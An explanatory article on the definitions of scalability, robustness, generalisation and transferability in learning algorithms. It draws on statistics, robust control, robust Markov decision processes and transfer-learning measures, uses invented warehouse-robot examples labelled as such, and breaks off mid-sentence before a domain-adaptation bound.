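# Scalability, robustness, generalisation and transferability of learning algorithms: how their definitions came apart

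## The four properties and the questions that separate them

Scalability, robustness, generalisation and transferability are four properties by which researchers judge learning algorithms, the procedures that turn data or experience into a program for predicting or acting. The words come from different fields, among them statistics, control engineering, psychology and computing, and each brought its own way of measuring. As working definitions:

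- Scalability is how cost or performance changes as some size grows, such as the number of agents or the amount of computation.
- Robustness is how far performance holds up under a stated set of disturbances, often judged by the worst of them.
- Generalisation is performance on cases that did not occur in training, usually averaged over a distribution of cases.
- Transferability is how much earlier learning helps on a different task, compared with learning that task from nothing.

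### Learning from reward

Much of the evidence about these properties comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the basic loop, in which an agent receives an observation, uses its policy to choose an action, and then receives a new observation and a reward from the environment. For a warehouse robot, the environment is the floor, the shelves, the traffic and the physics of its wheels. The observation is the sensor readings, the action is a motor command, and the reward might be one point per delivered order.

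The policy is the rule that picks actions. The learning algorithm is separate from the policy and adjusts the numbers inside it (its parameters) based on past rewards, usually more slowly than the policy acts. When training ends, an engineer can discard the algorithm and keep the policy. In practice, the two are easy to confuse. A "robust algorithm" may be one whose training runs rarely fail, or one whose finished policies still work on a slippery floor, and an algorithm can have either kind of robustness without the other.

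The standard mathematical model of the loop is the Markov decision process. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each move from one state to another under a given action, a probability distribution over starting states, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state's probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

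The return is the total reward that a policy collects in one run. If a run has no fixed end, this total may be infinite, so researchers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and add up r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The discount also favours reaching rewards sooner: in Murphy's example with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Because chance affects every step, the usual goal is the policy with the highest expected return.

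Real robots rarely see the whole state. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the policy receives only an observation that depends on the state, so it may do better if it remembers what came before. For example, a robot that remembers a blocked aisle can avoid it even when the aisle is out of view.

### Several agents in one world

For a team of agents, Amato (2024) uses another model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, every agent chooses an action based on its own history of actions and observations. The actions together determine the next state, each agent gets its own partial view of the result, and the team receives one shared reward. Each agent's rule for choosing actions is its local policy, and the local policies together form the joint policy.

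The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each robot has five possible moves, four robots have 625 joint actions and sixteen have about 153 billion. A central controller that treats the team as one agent has to choose among them all. According to Amato, most methods therefore pool information during training and then let each agent act on its own observations. Designers can also let every agent learn separately, which requires the fewest assumptions.

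When agents learn side by side, each one influences both the environment and the learning process that the others experience, as *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. A robot that adopts a new route changes the traffic from which its neighbours are learning. For each robot, a new teammate is therefore a change in the environment, even if the shelves stay where they are.

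### Training, deployment and two ways of keeping score

During training, the algorithm changes the policy's parameters, and deployment is the use of the policy afterwards. A shift is any difference between training and deployment conditions. Much early work on deep reinforcement learning had no shift, because researchers tested a policy in the same environment they had trained it in. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, model the more realistic case as a collection of related environments, each specified by a "context" such as a level number or a friction value. The policy is trained on some contexts and tested on others. They call the test zero-shot when the algorithm gets no training on the test environments and no data from them beforehand.

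Once there are many environments, someone has to turn many returns into one number. Write R(π, T) for the expected return of a policy π when the transition probabilities are T. An average weights R(π, T) by how likely each T is. A worst-case score keeps only the lowest R(π, T) over an uncertainty set U, the stated collection of environments that the designer considers plausible. A robust Markov decision process asks for the policy that makes this lowest value as high as possible:

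maximise over π the minimum over T in U of R(π, T).

Grand-Clément describes this as a game against an adversary who picks the transition probabilities so as to hurt the policy.

One example in the same notes has only two possible worlds. The agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, one leading to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0, and then returns to the start. The good action is the first in world A and the second in world B, but the agent does not know which world it is in. With γ = 0.9, perfect play earns 4.74. If world A has a probability of 0.9, the policy without memory that has the best average always takes the first action. It earns 4.74 in world A and nothing in world B, which is 4.26 on average and 0 at worst. The policy without memory that has the best worst case tosses a coin every time and earns 2.37 in either world.

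A policy with memory does better both on average and in the worst case. It tosses the coin once to choose an action, then repeats that action if the result was good and switches if it was bad. It earns 4.29 whichever world it is in, without changing its parameters. Part of the apparent conflict between the average and the worst case came from not letting the policy react to what it had seen.

"Robust" can refer to average performance or to worst-case performance. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) recounts that control engineers have worked on both "average robust" control and methods that guard against the worst case. Domain randomisation varies a simulator's physical settings during training so that the policy will cope with a real machine. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) classes it as an average-case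 method and says it can therefore give less conservative control. However, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that if the range of settings is very wide, the policy may favour actions that are safe across the whole range and behave cautiously even on an ordinary robot.

### Five questions

The same experiment can be described by several of the four terms. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) trained policies on 18 simulated control tasks, then altered physical properties such as mass, friction and motor strength and ran the policies without further training. They call this zero-shot transfer, model it as generalisation across contexts, and interpret the results as robustness to mismatched dynamics. Each label is defensible, but a reader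 couldn't work out from any of them what the experimenters did.

Five questions, adapted from *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Hady and colleagues, 2025), recover that information. The paper raised them because, by its account, authors apply the four terms to different objects and different kinds of change.

1. What do the evaluators judge? It may be the learning algorithm, a trained policy or the test itself. A test is poor if it changes so many things together that nobody can say which one caused a failure.
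2. What changes? Candidates include the layout, the physics, the reward, the number of agents and the partners.
3. When does it change? A designer may choose a larger team before training starts, a floor may be wetter at deployment than in training, and a robot may break down in the middle of a run.
4. What adjustment do the evaluators allow? Hu and colleagues distinguish reuse with fixed parameters, extra information about the task or the partners as an input, further training, and training a new policy outright. The extra data, practice or updating allowed is the adaptation cost.
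5. How do they score success? They may take an average, a worst case, a drop from training performance, a gain over a learner that starts from nothing, or the hours needed to reach a target.

In the experiment above, Hamed and colleagues judged trained policies, changed physical parameters between training and test, allowed no adjustment, and reported the spread of returns over 15 fixed environments in each of two test conditions.

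### An invented example: two learners in a warehouse

The numbers below are invented, as are the two learning algorithms, P and Q. Each algorithm trains a policy for a team of warehouse robots, and the score is orders per hour. The new task might be the same work with an added rule that frozen goods go last.

| Measure | P | Q | Starting from nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on training layouts | 90 | 80 | – |
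| Score on new layouts | 85 | 78 | – |
| Score under the worst disturbance | 30 | 65 | – |
| New task, at once | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| New task, after ten hours of practice | 80 | 60 | 55 |
| Training hours to reach a score of 75, 4 robots | 10 | 20 | – |
| The same, 8 robots | 100 | 40 | – |
| The same, 16 robots | 1,000 | 80 | – |

Q is clearly more robust than P. It keeps 65 orders an hour under the worst disturbance, against 30 for P, and falls less from its own training score (15 against 60). This result depends on scoring by the worst case. Suppose the worst disturbance occurs in a fraction q of working hours, and performance in the other hours matches performance on the new layouts. P then averages 85 − 55q and Q averages 78 − 13q, so P is ahead when q is below one sixth. P is the better choice for a manager who expects trouble one hour in ten and cares only about the monthly total, while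 Q is better for a manager whose contract has a penalty for any hour below 60.

P generalises better if we compare scores on new layouts, where it gets 85 to Q's 78. Many researchers also report the generalisation gap, which is training performance minus performance on unseen cases. Q does better on this measure, with a gap of 2 against P's 5. Kirk and colleagues discuss this pattern. They see a reason to prefer the smaller gap when an algorithm will be used in an unfamiliar setting, since its performance there is less likely to differ from what its users saw in training. But a policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero, and they recommend comparing test scores first, then using the gap to break ties or to help users who need assurance more than a high expected score. By that advice, P generalises better than Q.

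Transfer results depend on how much practice is allowed. With none, Q scores 50, P scores 20, and a learner with no earlier training scores 0. After ten hours, P scores 80, 25 more than the learner with no earlier training, while Q's advantage over that learner has shrunk from 50 to 5. If P and Q both improved at a steady rate, P would overtake Q after six hours, so evaluators who stopped at five and seven hours would report different winners.

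Scalability likewise covers two things, the training time at a given team size and how fast that time grows with the team. At four robots, P needs half as much training time as Q. Each doubling of the team then multiplies P's hours by ten and Q's by two, so at sixteen robots P needs 1,000 hours and Q needs 80. Q's training time is five hours per robot, whereas P's grows roughly as the 3.3rd power of the team size. If those patterns hold between the listed sizes, the two curves cross between five and six robots. The owner of a four-robot warehouse therefore gains nothing from Q's slower growth. Unlike the layout scores, these rows measure the algorithms themselves, and nobody could work out how much training time P needs by watching its finished policy at work.

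Reversals of this kind also occur in real comparisons. Hamed and colleagues compared three reinforcement-learning algorithms: PPO, which learns from fresh experience gathered by the current policy; SAC, which reuses stored experience; and TD-MPC2, which learns a model of the environment and plans with it. SAC and TD-MPC2 generally reached strong performance in fewer interactions with the simulator, but PPO often reached it in less wall-clock time, because it ran 2,048 copies of the simulator in parallel while the other two ran in their standard single-environment set-ups. Some of the reversal may therefore be due to the configurations rather than the algorithms, and the comparison does not show how SAC and TD-MPC2 would perform with parallel simulators.

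## Generalisation and robustness up to 2012: average-case and worst-case guarantees

Statisticians and control engineers had exact definitions of generalisation and robustness decades before deep reinforcement learning. In statistics, generalisation concerned the difference between a predictor's error on the examples it learned from and its error on new examples from the same source. In control, robustness concerned how well a controller was guaranteed to work when the real machine differed from the engineer's model of it. A generalisation guarantee weights each case by how often it occurs, whereas a robustness guarantee holds for every machine in a stated set, however unlikely.

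### Generalisation as a bound on a gap

A rule for predicting which parcels will arrive late might be wrong on 10% of 1,000 past parcels. If the warehouse chose the rule before looking at those parcels, the 1,000 predictions behave like tosses of a biased coin, and the observed error rate is probably close to the true one. A learning algorithm, however, uses the sample to select its rule. Among many candidate rules, a few will fit the sample well by luck, and the algorithm is likely to select one of them, so the error rate on the sample tends to be lower than the true one.

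The usual remedy is a bound that holds for all the candidates at once. It assumes that past and future parcels are independent draws from one probability distribution. For one rule fixed in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the error rate on n examples misses the true rate by more than ε. That probability is at most 2e^(−2nε²). With N candidate rules, the probability that any of them misses by more than ε is at most N times as large. Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds for every candidate with probability at least 1 − δ:

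|training error − true error| ≤ √[(ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2n].

With 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.073 for 1,000 examples, 0.023 for 10,000 and 0.007 for 100,000. If the chosen rule is wrong on 10% of 10,000 past parcels, the warehouse can be 95% confident that it will be wrong on between 7.7% and 12.3% of new ones. With 10,000 examples, increasing the number of candidates to a million would raise the right-hand side only from 0.023 to 0.030, because it depends on N only through the logarithm of N.

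This formula fails if there are infinitely many candidates, such as "late if the distance exceeds a kilometres" for every possible a. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, got around the problem by counting the different ways in which the rules can split a sample into "late" and "on time". Their growth function m(r) is the largest number of splits that the rules can produce on any r points. Distance thresholds can split r points in only r + 1 ways. They proved that m(r) either equals 2^r for every r, so that some rule fits any set of answers whatever, or never exceeds r^k + 1 for some fixed k. They also proved that, once n is at least 2/ε², the probability that any rule misses by more than ε is at most

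4 m(2n) e^(−ε²n/8).

The 2n appears because the proof compares error rates on two samples of size n, and the candidates can split those 2n points in at most m(2n) ways. If m grows like a power of n, the exponential shrinks faster than m grows, and the bound goes to zero. For thresholds and ε = 0.1, the bound is 77 at 5,000 examples, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. It falls to 0.30 at 10,000 examples and is below 0.05 from about 11,550. The simpler formula needs only 530 examples for the same accuracy with 1,000 candidates, so the 1971 constants are very loose. The lasting result was the condition under which learning from infinitely many candidates is possible.

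Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, added a limit on computing time. In Valiant's definition, an algorithm learns a class of concepts if it runs in polynomial time and, with probability at least 1 − 1/h, outputs a program that misses at most a fraction 1/h of the concept's true examples and never accepts a false one. For example, if an urn holds S kinds of marble in unknown proportions, 2h(S + ln h) draws with h = 100 give at least a 99% chance that the kinds not yet seen make up at most 1% of the urn. For ten kinds, that is about 2,900 draws. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues later connected this definition with the growth function through the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points that a class of rules can split in every possible way.

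Both theories give guarantees that cover the worst case in the sense that they hold for any distribution. But the training examples and the test cases must come from the same distribution. If a warehouse collects its 10,000 parcels in summer and uses the rule in winter, the figure of 0.023 no longer applies, and collecting 100,000 summer parcels wouldn't help.

### Robustness to bad data

In statistics, "robust" mostly describes an estimate that a few corrupted data points cannot ruin. Suppose five deliveries took 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 minutes. The mean and the median are both 10. If a clerk records the 12 as 1,200, the mean rises to 247.6 but the median stays at 10.

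Peter Huber gave robustness a mathematical form in 1964. He assumed that a fraction 1 − ε of the data comes from a well-behaved distribution and the remaining ε from any distribution, and looked for the estimator with the smallest worst-case variance over all such contaminations. The solution treats small deviations as the mean does and caps the effect of large ones. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Frank Hampel added two measures that statisticians still use. The influence function measures how the estimate changes when a tiny amount of data is added at a given point, and the breakdown point is the smallest fraction of bad data that can push the estimate arbitrarily far. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, because one bad value is enough, while the median has a breakdown point of one half.

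This protection makes estimates less precise when the data are clean. For a large sample from a normal distribution, the median's variance is about 57% higher than the mean's, so a statistician needs about 57% more data to match the mean's precision. Huber and Hampel's robustness is also limited to errors in the data used to compute an estimate. It doesn't cover later changes in conditions, so a delivery forecast may be unaffected by clerical errors in past records and still fail when the roads freeze.

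### Robustness to an unknown machine

A control engineer wants a guarantee that holds for every machine the controller might have to steer. Let x be a robot's distance from the centre line of its aisle. Each second, the robot's own motion multiplies x by a, and the controller subtracts kx, so the new distance is (a − k)x. The engineer's best estimate of a is 0.7, but depending on load and wear, a could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.8.

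If the estimate is right, k = 0.7 removes the whole error in one second, but if a is really 1.8, the error grows by 10% every second and the robot hits a shelf. With k = 1.15, no robot in the range keeps more than 65% of its error each second. The typical robot recovers more slowly, however, because it keeps 45% of its error each second instead of none. The guarantee also depends on how widely a can vary. If its possible values spanned a range of 2 or more, no constant k would work for all of them.

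This calculation does not use probabilities. A robot with a = 1.8 counts as much as one with a = 0.7, even if only one in a million of the factory's robots has a = 1.8. *Robust Convex Optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 1998) applies the same kind of requirement to general optimisation problems, where the constraints must hold for all data in an uncertainty set.

### Robust Markov decision processes

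The robust Markov decision process extended the worst-case approach to sequential decisions with random outcomes. Its max-min objective is the highest worst-case return over an uncertainty set. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, developed the theory independently, and journal versions of both appeared in 2005. The researchers were motivated by statistical error, since designers estimate transition probabilities from records, and the policy that is best for the estimates can do badly when the estimates are slightly off.

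Both papers build the uncertainty set from the same records. Nilim and El Ghaoui count how often each action in each state led to each next state, then include in the set all transition probabilities under which those counts would be reasonably likely. If the designer chooses the likelihood cut-off so that the set contains the true probabilities with, say, 95% confidence, then the true return is at least the worst-case return with the same confidence. This set shrinks as records accumulate, much as the generalisation bound does, but a set designed to allow for wet floors or worn wheels need not.

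To find a good policy, both methods modify the Bellman equation, which defines the value V(s) of a state as the best expected return from there on. In the robust version, P(s, a) is the set of plausible next-state distributions p after action a in state s:

V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′)[r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where the sum runs over the next states s′. Suppose a robot has to choose between a main aisle and a side aisle, with no immediate reward and γ = 0.9. The main aisle leads to a clear junction worth 10 or a jam worth 2. The designer estimates the probability of a jam at 0.2 but cannot rule out anything from 0.1 to 0.4. The side aisle always leads to a state worth 7. At the estimate, the main aisle is worth 0.9 × 8.4 = 7.56 and the side aisle 6.3, so an ordinary planner takes the main aisle. At the worst plausible value, the main aisle is worth 0.9 × 6.8 = 6.12,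 and a robust planner takes the side aisle.

A computer can solve the equation by starting from any guess for V and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. As *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) recounts, this operation is a contraction with a single fixed point, like the ordinary version. With γ = 0.9, each round shrinks the largest error to at most 90% of its previous size, so 44 rounds shrink it to under 1% of its original size. Unlike the ordinary version, each round also requires solving the inner minimisation. For their sets, Nilim and El Ghaoui reduced this to a search over one variable, which adds only a logarithmic factor to the running time.

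In Iyengar's timings with 500 states and a 95% confidence level, robust value iteration took 8.8 seconds and the ordinary method took 4.7. At 2,000 states the times were 650 and 136 seconds, although both methods needed about 154 rounds. Iyengar warned that neither program was optimised. In simulated problems about when to stop and collect a payoff, the robust policy's return was about 15% lower than the ordinary policy's under the estimated probabilities, but its worst-case return was more than 2.5 times as high. The two policies differed in only a few states, which may explain why the robust policy improved the worst case so much while losing so little under the estimated probabilities. Iyengar called these experiments, which used randomly generated problems, preliminary.

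### What rectangularity assumes

The robust Bellman equation considers one state and one action at a time. That is legitimate only if the worst choice in one place doesn't restrict the choices elsewhere. Iyengar called this condition rectangularity, a term that Shapiro (2014) traces to the economists Epstein and Schneider. Rectangularity lets the adversary who picks the transition probabilities choose separately for every state and action, and again on every visit. (With several learning agents, the adversary may also stand for other players.)

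Iyengar gives an example in which this goes wrong. An urn holds 90 balls, of which exactly 30 are red and the rest are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and then reveals its colour. If there are between 9 and 45 blue balls, the chance that the ball is not green is between 43% and 83%, and the chance that a non-green ball is red is between 40% and 77%. Both depend on the same unknown number of blue balls, and their product, the chance of drawing red, is always one third. A rectangular model lets the adversary assume 9 blue balls at the first step and 45 at the second, or the reverse. The chance of red in the model therefore ranges from 17% to 64%, even though exactly 30 of the 90 balls are known to be red.

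The effect is even stronger in Grand-Clément's example with two possible worlds, where a policy with memory earned 4.29 in either world. If the adversary chooses separately for each state and action, it can make both actions bad. The robust Bellman equation then gives a value of zero, and every policy has the same worst case, so the criterion does not separate sensible policies from foolish ones.

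Iyengar advised considering how quickly conditions change. On a road network, traffic may well have changed by the time a driver returns to the same junction, so separate choices are reasonable. They are less reasonable in a data network, where a packet may return to a node before anything has changed. Nilim and El Ghaoui also distinguished fixed probabilities from those that vary over time. They found the fixed case statistically more natural but hard to solve over a finite number of steps, so they used the varying case as a pessimistic substitute. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) reports that most applications still assume rectangularity, because general sets with linked uncertainties are intractable. A worst-case figure from such a model may therefore describe an environment that could not exist.

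### Between the average and the worst case

Suppose a warehouse has three possible conditions: a dry floor with probability 0.90, a wet floor with probability 0.09 and a broken conveyor with probability 0.01. Two policies earn these returns:

| | Dry floor (0.90) | Wet floor (0.09) | Broken conveyor (0.01) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 100 | 80 | 0 | 97.2 | 0 |
| Policy B | 85 | 85 | 80 | 84.95 | 80 |

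A scores 12.25 points higher than B on average but 80 points lower in the worst case. B would still be better by the worst-case criterion if the conveyor broke only once in a million runs.

Distributionally robust optimisation lies between average-case and worst-case optimisation. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe it as choosing the decision that performs best under the worst distribution in an ambiguity set, a family of probability distributions consistent with what the decision-maker knows. *Scenario Reduction for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) notes that the average and the strict worst case are both special cases. The method reduces to the ordinary average when the set contains only one distribution, and to the strict worst case when it contains every distribution, because the worst distribution can then put all its probability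 on the most harmful condition.

Huber's contamination model supplies a convenient family of sets in between. Let the true probabilities be a mixture, with weight 1 − ρ on the manager's estimates and weight ρ on any distribution the adversary likes. The adversary puts all of its share on the policy's worst condition, so the score is

(1 − ρ) × average return + ρ × worst return.

| ρ | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
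|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.2 | 84.95 | A |
| 0.05 | 92.3 | 84.7 | A |
| 0.10 | 87.5 | 84.5 | A |
| 0.20 | 77.8 | 84.0 | B |
| 0.50 | 48.6 | 82.5 | B |
| 1 | 0 | 80 | B |

The scores are equal at ρ = 12.25/92.25, or about 0.133. At that point the adversary has raised the probability of a broken conveyor from 1% to about 14%. The manager can then ask whether the 1% estimate could be that far off. With ten years of maintenance records, the estimate is probably closer than that, and A is the better choice. For a new conveyor with no history, B is easier to defend. The method doesn't choose ρ, so two people who both call their policy "distributionally robust" may have used very different values.

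### When robustness implies generalisation

In the work above, robustness and generalisation are separate properties. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, proved that one kind of robustness implies generalisation. They started from robust optimisation, where earlier work had shown that two standard learning methods, the support vector machine and the Lasso, in effect minimise training error under the worst small change to the training examples. The same idea was later used in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that image classifiers mislabel them.

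Their definition concerns a learning algorithm and the loss, or penalty, of the predictor it produces. Divide all possible examples into K cells before seeing any data. The algorithm is (K, ε)-robust if, whenever a training example and any other possible example are in the same cell, the predictor's losses on the two differ by at most ε. The value of ε may depend on the training set. If the n training examples are independent draws from one distribution and no loss exceeds M, then with probability at least 1 − δ

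|expected loss − training loss| ≤ ε + M√[(2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n].

The proof has two steps. First, replacing training examples with new ones from the same cell changes the average loss by at most ε. Second, the share of training examples in each cell may differ from the cell's true probability. The square root term bounds the sum of these differences, and each unit of difference can change the loss by at most M.

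With 100 cells, 100,000 examples, ε = 0.02, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 0.02 + 0.038 = 0.058. Smaller cells reduce ε but increase K. If each example consists of two measurements, dividing each measurement into ten intervals gives 100 cells. Six measurements give a million cells, which require almost a billion examples to keep the second term at 0.038. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) later weakened the dependence on K. Deep networks can also need tiny cells to keep ε small. In a ten-layer network where the absolute weights into each unit sum to 2, the loss can change about a thousand times as fast as the input under Xu and Mannor's bound.

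The theorem bounds the gap between training loss and expected loss, but not the loss itself. An algorithm that ignores its data and always predicts "on time" is perfectly robust in this sense. If late parcels form one cell and punctual parcels another, all the losses within a cell are identical, so K = 2 and ε = 0 however often the prediction is wrong.

Xu and Mannor also showed that a weaker property, weak robustness, is equivalent to generalisation. An algorithm is weakly robust if its average loss on test samples exceeds its training loss by no more than an amount that vanishes as n grows, for all test samples in some collection whose probability tends to one. This holds if and only if the algorithm generalises, in the sense that its expected loss does not stay above its training loss. They conclude that robustness is fundamental for learning to work. That is true of weak robustness, but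 its definition is already close to a restatement of generalisation, since it considers only test samples that are typical of the training distribution. The cell-based property is sufficient for generalisation but not necessary. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) observes that a model that generalises well may come from an algorithm that lacks this property.

Neither result covers robustness in the control engineer's sense. Suppose an algorithm always returns policy A, the loss is (100 − return)/100, and each of the three warehouse conditions is a cell. Losses within a cell are identical, so the algorithm is (3, 0)-robust. With 10,000 training runs and δ = 0.05, the theorem puts A's average return in training within 3.2 points of its true average of 97.2. This is correct, but A still earns nothing when the conveyor breaks. Xu and Mannor's condition compares losses within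 a cell, whereas a control guarantee would require a low loss in every cell. Their condition also does not restrict the loss in a cell without training examples. In 50 training runs, there is a 61% chance that the conveyor never breaks, which would leave that cell empty.

The theorem also assumes that the training and deployment distributions are the same. Xu and Mannor conjectured that a similar bound would hold for slightly mismatched distributions, with an extra term for the size of the mismatch. Extending their proof to a second distribution gives one such term, M times the sum over cells of the absolute difference between the training and deployment probabilities. More training data does not reduce this term. If the conveyor is broken in every deployment run, the sum is 0.90 + 0.09 + 0.99 = 1.98. Losses here lie between 0 and 1, so a bound of 1.98 does not exclude any possible loss.

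## Transfer and scalability up to 2010: reusing experience and growing in size

Generalisation and robustness concern how well a predictor or controller performs on some set of cases. Transfer is a comparison with a baseline, so a learner can show strong transfer and still perform badly. Scalability is a rate of change, so even a slow program can be highly scalable. Psychologists were measuring transfer by 1901, and scalability comes from the design of parallel computers.

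### Transfer in people

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested whether practice at one exercise improves attention and accuracy in general, as schools hoped. Their subjects practised marking one kind of word on printed pages, then took tests on other kinds. One subject, W, spent about 250 minutes marking English verbs, and the time for a fixed amount of this work fell from 617 to 431 seconds. On other parts of speech, W's time fell only from 42 minutes 36 seconds to 40 minutes 55 seconds, and errors rose from 15 to 50.

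A small gain in speed may not be transfer, because people get faster when they take a test twice. Thorndike and Woodworth therefore gave three of their tests twice to eight people who had no training in between. On the second attempt, they needed 95%, 91% and 86% of their original time, though they missed more words. If a trained subject became 10% faster on such a test, that was little or no evidence of transfer. The pages also varied in difficulty, and Thorndike and Woodworth warned against taking individual records too seriously.

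Thorndike and Woodworth thought that practice carried over where two tasks shared "identical elements". For example, subjects who had practised finding words with both *e* and *s* improved most in accuracy at finding words with both *s* and *p*, and words with both *e* and *r*. On this account, calling a skill transferable requires naming the task it is supposed to transfer to.

### Transfer in machines

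Thrun ran a similar comparison with computer programs in *Is Learning The n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning The First?* The programs had to tell pictures of a shoe from pictures of sunglasses. Some were also given 100 pictures of each of five other objects, such as a hammer and a book. A program can learn from these pictures that lighting and viewing angle don't change what an object is. One method used them to train a neural network to judge whether two pictures show the same object, and then compared each new picture with the known shoe.

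With a single picture each of the shoe and the sunglasses, this method classified 75.2% of test pictures correctly. An ordinary neural network with no earlier experience managed 59.7%, and guessing would give 50%. With twenty training examples, this method scored 87.3% and the ordinary network 88.4%, a difference within the margin of error. Another transfer method trained a network on the new pictures and used the old ones only for guidance, which the new pictures could override. It reached 90.8%.

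Thrun and Pratt's *Learning to Learn* (1998) brought together research on learning across many tasks. In its chapter *Lifelong Learning Algorithms*, Thrun (1998) again found that transfer methods beat comparable single-task methods when training data were scarce. Vilalta and Drissi describe the aim of such work as finding the best learning strategy as the number of tasks increases.

Baxter's *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* connects this aim with the statistical theory of generalisation. The learner is given several tasks drawn from one distribution and searches for a set of candidate rules that contains a good rule for each. Baxter bounds how many tasks, and how many examples of each, are enough to make the set likely to contain a good rule for a new task from the same distribution. Transfer here means generalising from old tasks to new ones, though the learner still needs examples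 of the new task to find the good rule.

### Five measures and two learning curves

Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, surveyed methods that carry experience from a source task to a target task. They discuss five measures, each of which compares a learner that uses transfer with one that starts from nothing:

- Jumpstart, or head start, is the gain in performance on the target task before any learning there.
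- Asymptotic performance is the gain in the final level that the learner reaches.
- Total reward is the gain in reward added up over the whole of learning, which is the area under the learning curve.
- The transfer ratio is that gain in area divided by the area without transfer.
- Time to threshold is the reduction in the learning time needed to reach a chosen level of performance.

Suppose two transfer methods, A and B, train warehouse robots for a new building. Method A copies the whole policy from the old building, while method B keeps only what the robots learned about recognising obstacles. The invented figures below are orders delivered per shift. The policy changes only between shifts, so the first shift measures performance before any practice in the new building.

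| Shift | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 150 |
| Method A | 40 | 44 | 48 | 52 | 56 | 60 | 300 |
| Method B | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 320 |

The measures rank the two methods in opposite orders:

| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumpstart | 40 | 10 | A |
| Gain in performance at shift 6 | 10 | 30 | B |
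| Gain in total reward, 4 shifts | 124 | 100 | A |
| Gain in total reward, 6 shifts | 150 | 170 | B |
| Transfer ratio, 6 shifts | 1.00 | 1.13 | B |
| First shift with at least 40 orders | 1 | 3 | A |
| First shift with at least 60 orders | 6 | 4 | B |

The methods are the same in every row. A manager who needs the robots for four shifts or fewer would choose A, and one opening a permanent site would choose B.

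Taylor and Stone point out weaknesses in each measure. Jumpstart does not measure learning on the target task. Final performance is hard to establish because experimenters may not know when learning has finished. In the table, the learner without transfer is still gaining ten orders a shift at shift 6, and at that rate it would catch up with B by shift 9. Total reward depends on when the experiment stops, and time to threshold depends on which threshold the experimenters choose.

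The transfer ratio also depends on how the designer writes the reward. Doubling all rewards leaves the ratio unchanged, but adding a constant changes it. If every learner got a bonus of 50 per shift, A's ratio would fall from 1.00 to 150/450, or 0.33, although the robots would behave as before. Taylor and Stone recommend using several measures together and doubt that a single ranking of methods is possible.

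They also ask whether the time spent on earlier training should count. With a threshold of 40 orders, A saves four shifts compared with starting from nothing. If the robots trained in the old building only to prepare for the new one, and that took ten shifts, A needs six more shifts overall. If the old building needed the robots trained anyway, the ten shifts don't count against A, and it still saves four. Most of the methods in the survey relied on a human to choose the source task, yet their evaluations left out the time spent training on that task. That is fair if the source training would have happened anyway, but otherwise it overstates the benefit of transfer.

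### Negative transfer

Negative transfer is transfer that makes a learner worse than it would have been without the earlier experience. Suppose method C copies a policy from a building where the one-way aisles run in the opposite direction. The robots have to unlearn the old directions, and deliver 0, 0, 10, 30, 60 and 70 orders in the six shifts. Transfer is negative by two measures: C takes longer than the learner without transfer to reach 20 orders per shift, and its total after four shifts is 40 against 60. After six shifts, however, C's total is 170 against 150, so the same run also shows positive transfer.

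Transfer is negative when a policy does worse than a fresh learner would have, so a low score alone is not evidence of it. A policy that delivers 90 orders shows negative transfer if a fresh learner would have delivered 95, and one that delivers 5 shows positive transfer if a fresh learner would have delivered none. Taylor and Stone give a similar warning about comparing machines with people. Practice on other tasks hardly helps people with a task they already find easy, so a program could look better at transfer than a person while performing extremely poorly.

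One defence is to choose source tasks that resemble the target, but it is hard to tell in advance which tasks are alike. Taylor and Stone describe work by Carroll and Seppi, who proposed three measures of task similarity and found that none was always best.

### A bound for a predictor that does not change

The statistical bounds on generalisation did not apply to a warehouse that learned to predict late parcels in summer and used the same rule in winter. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for this situation. A domain here is a distribution of inputs together with the correct answers. Let S be the source domain (summer), T the target domain (winter), and H the class of predictors from which the learner chooses. For every predictor h in H,

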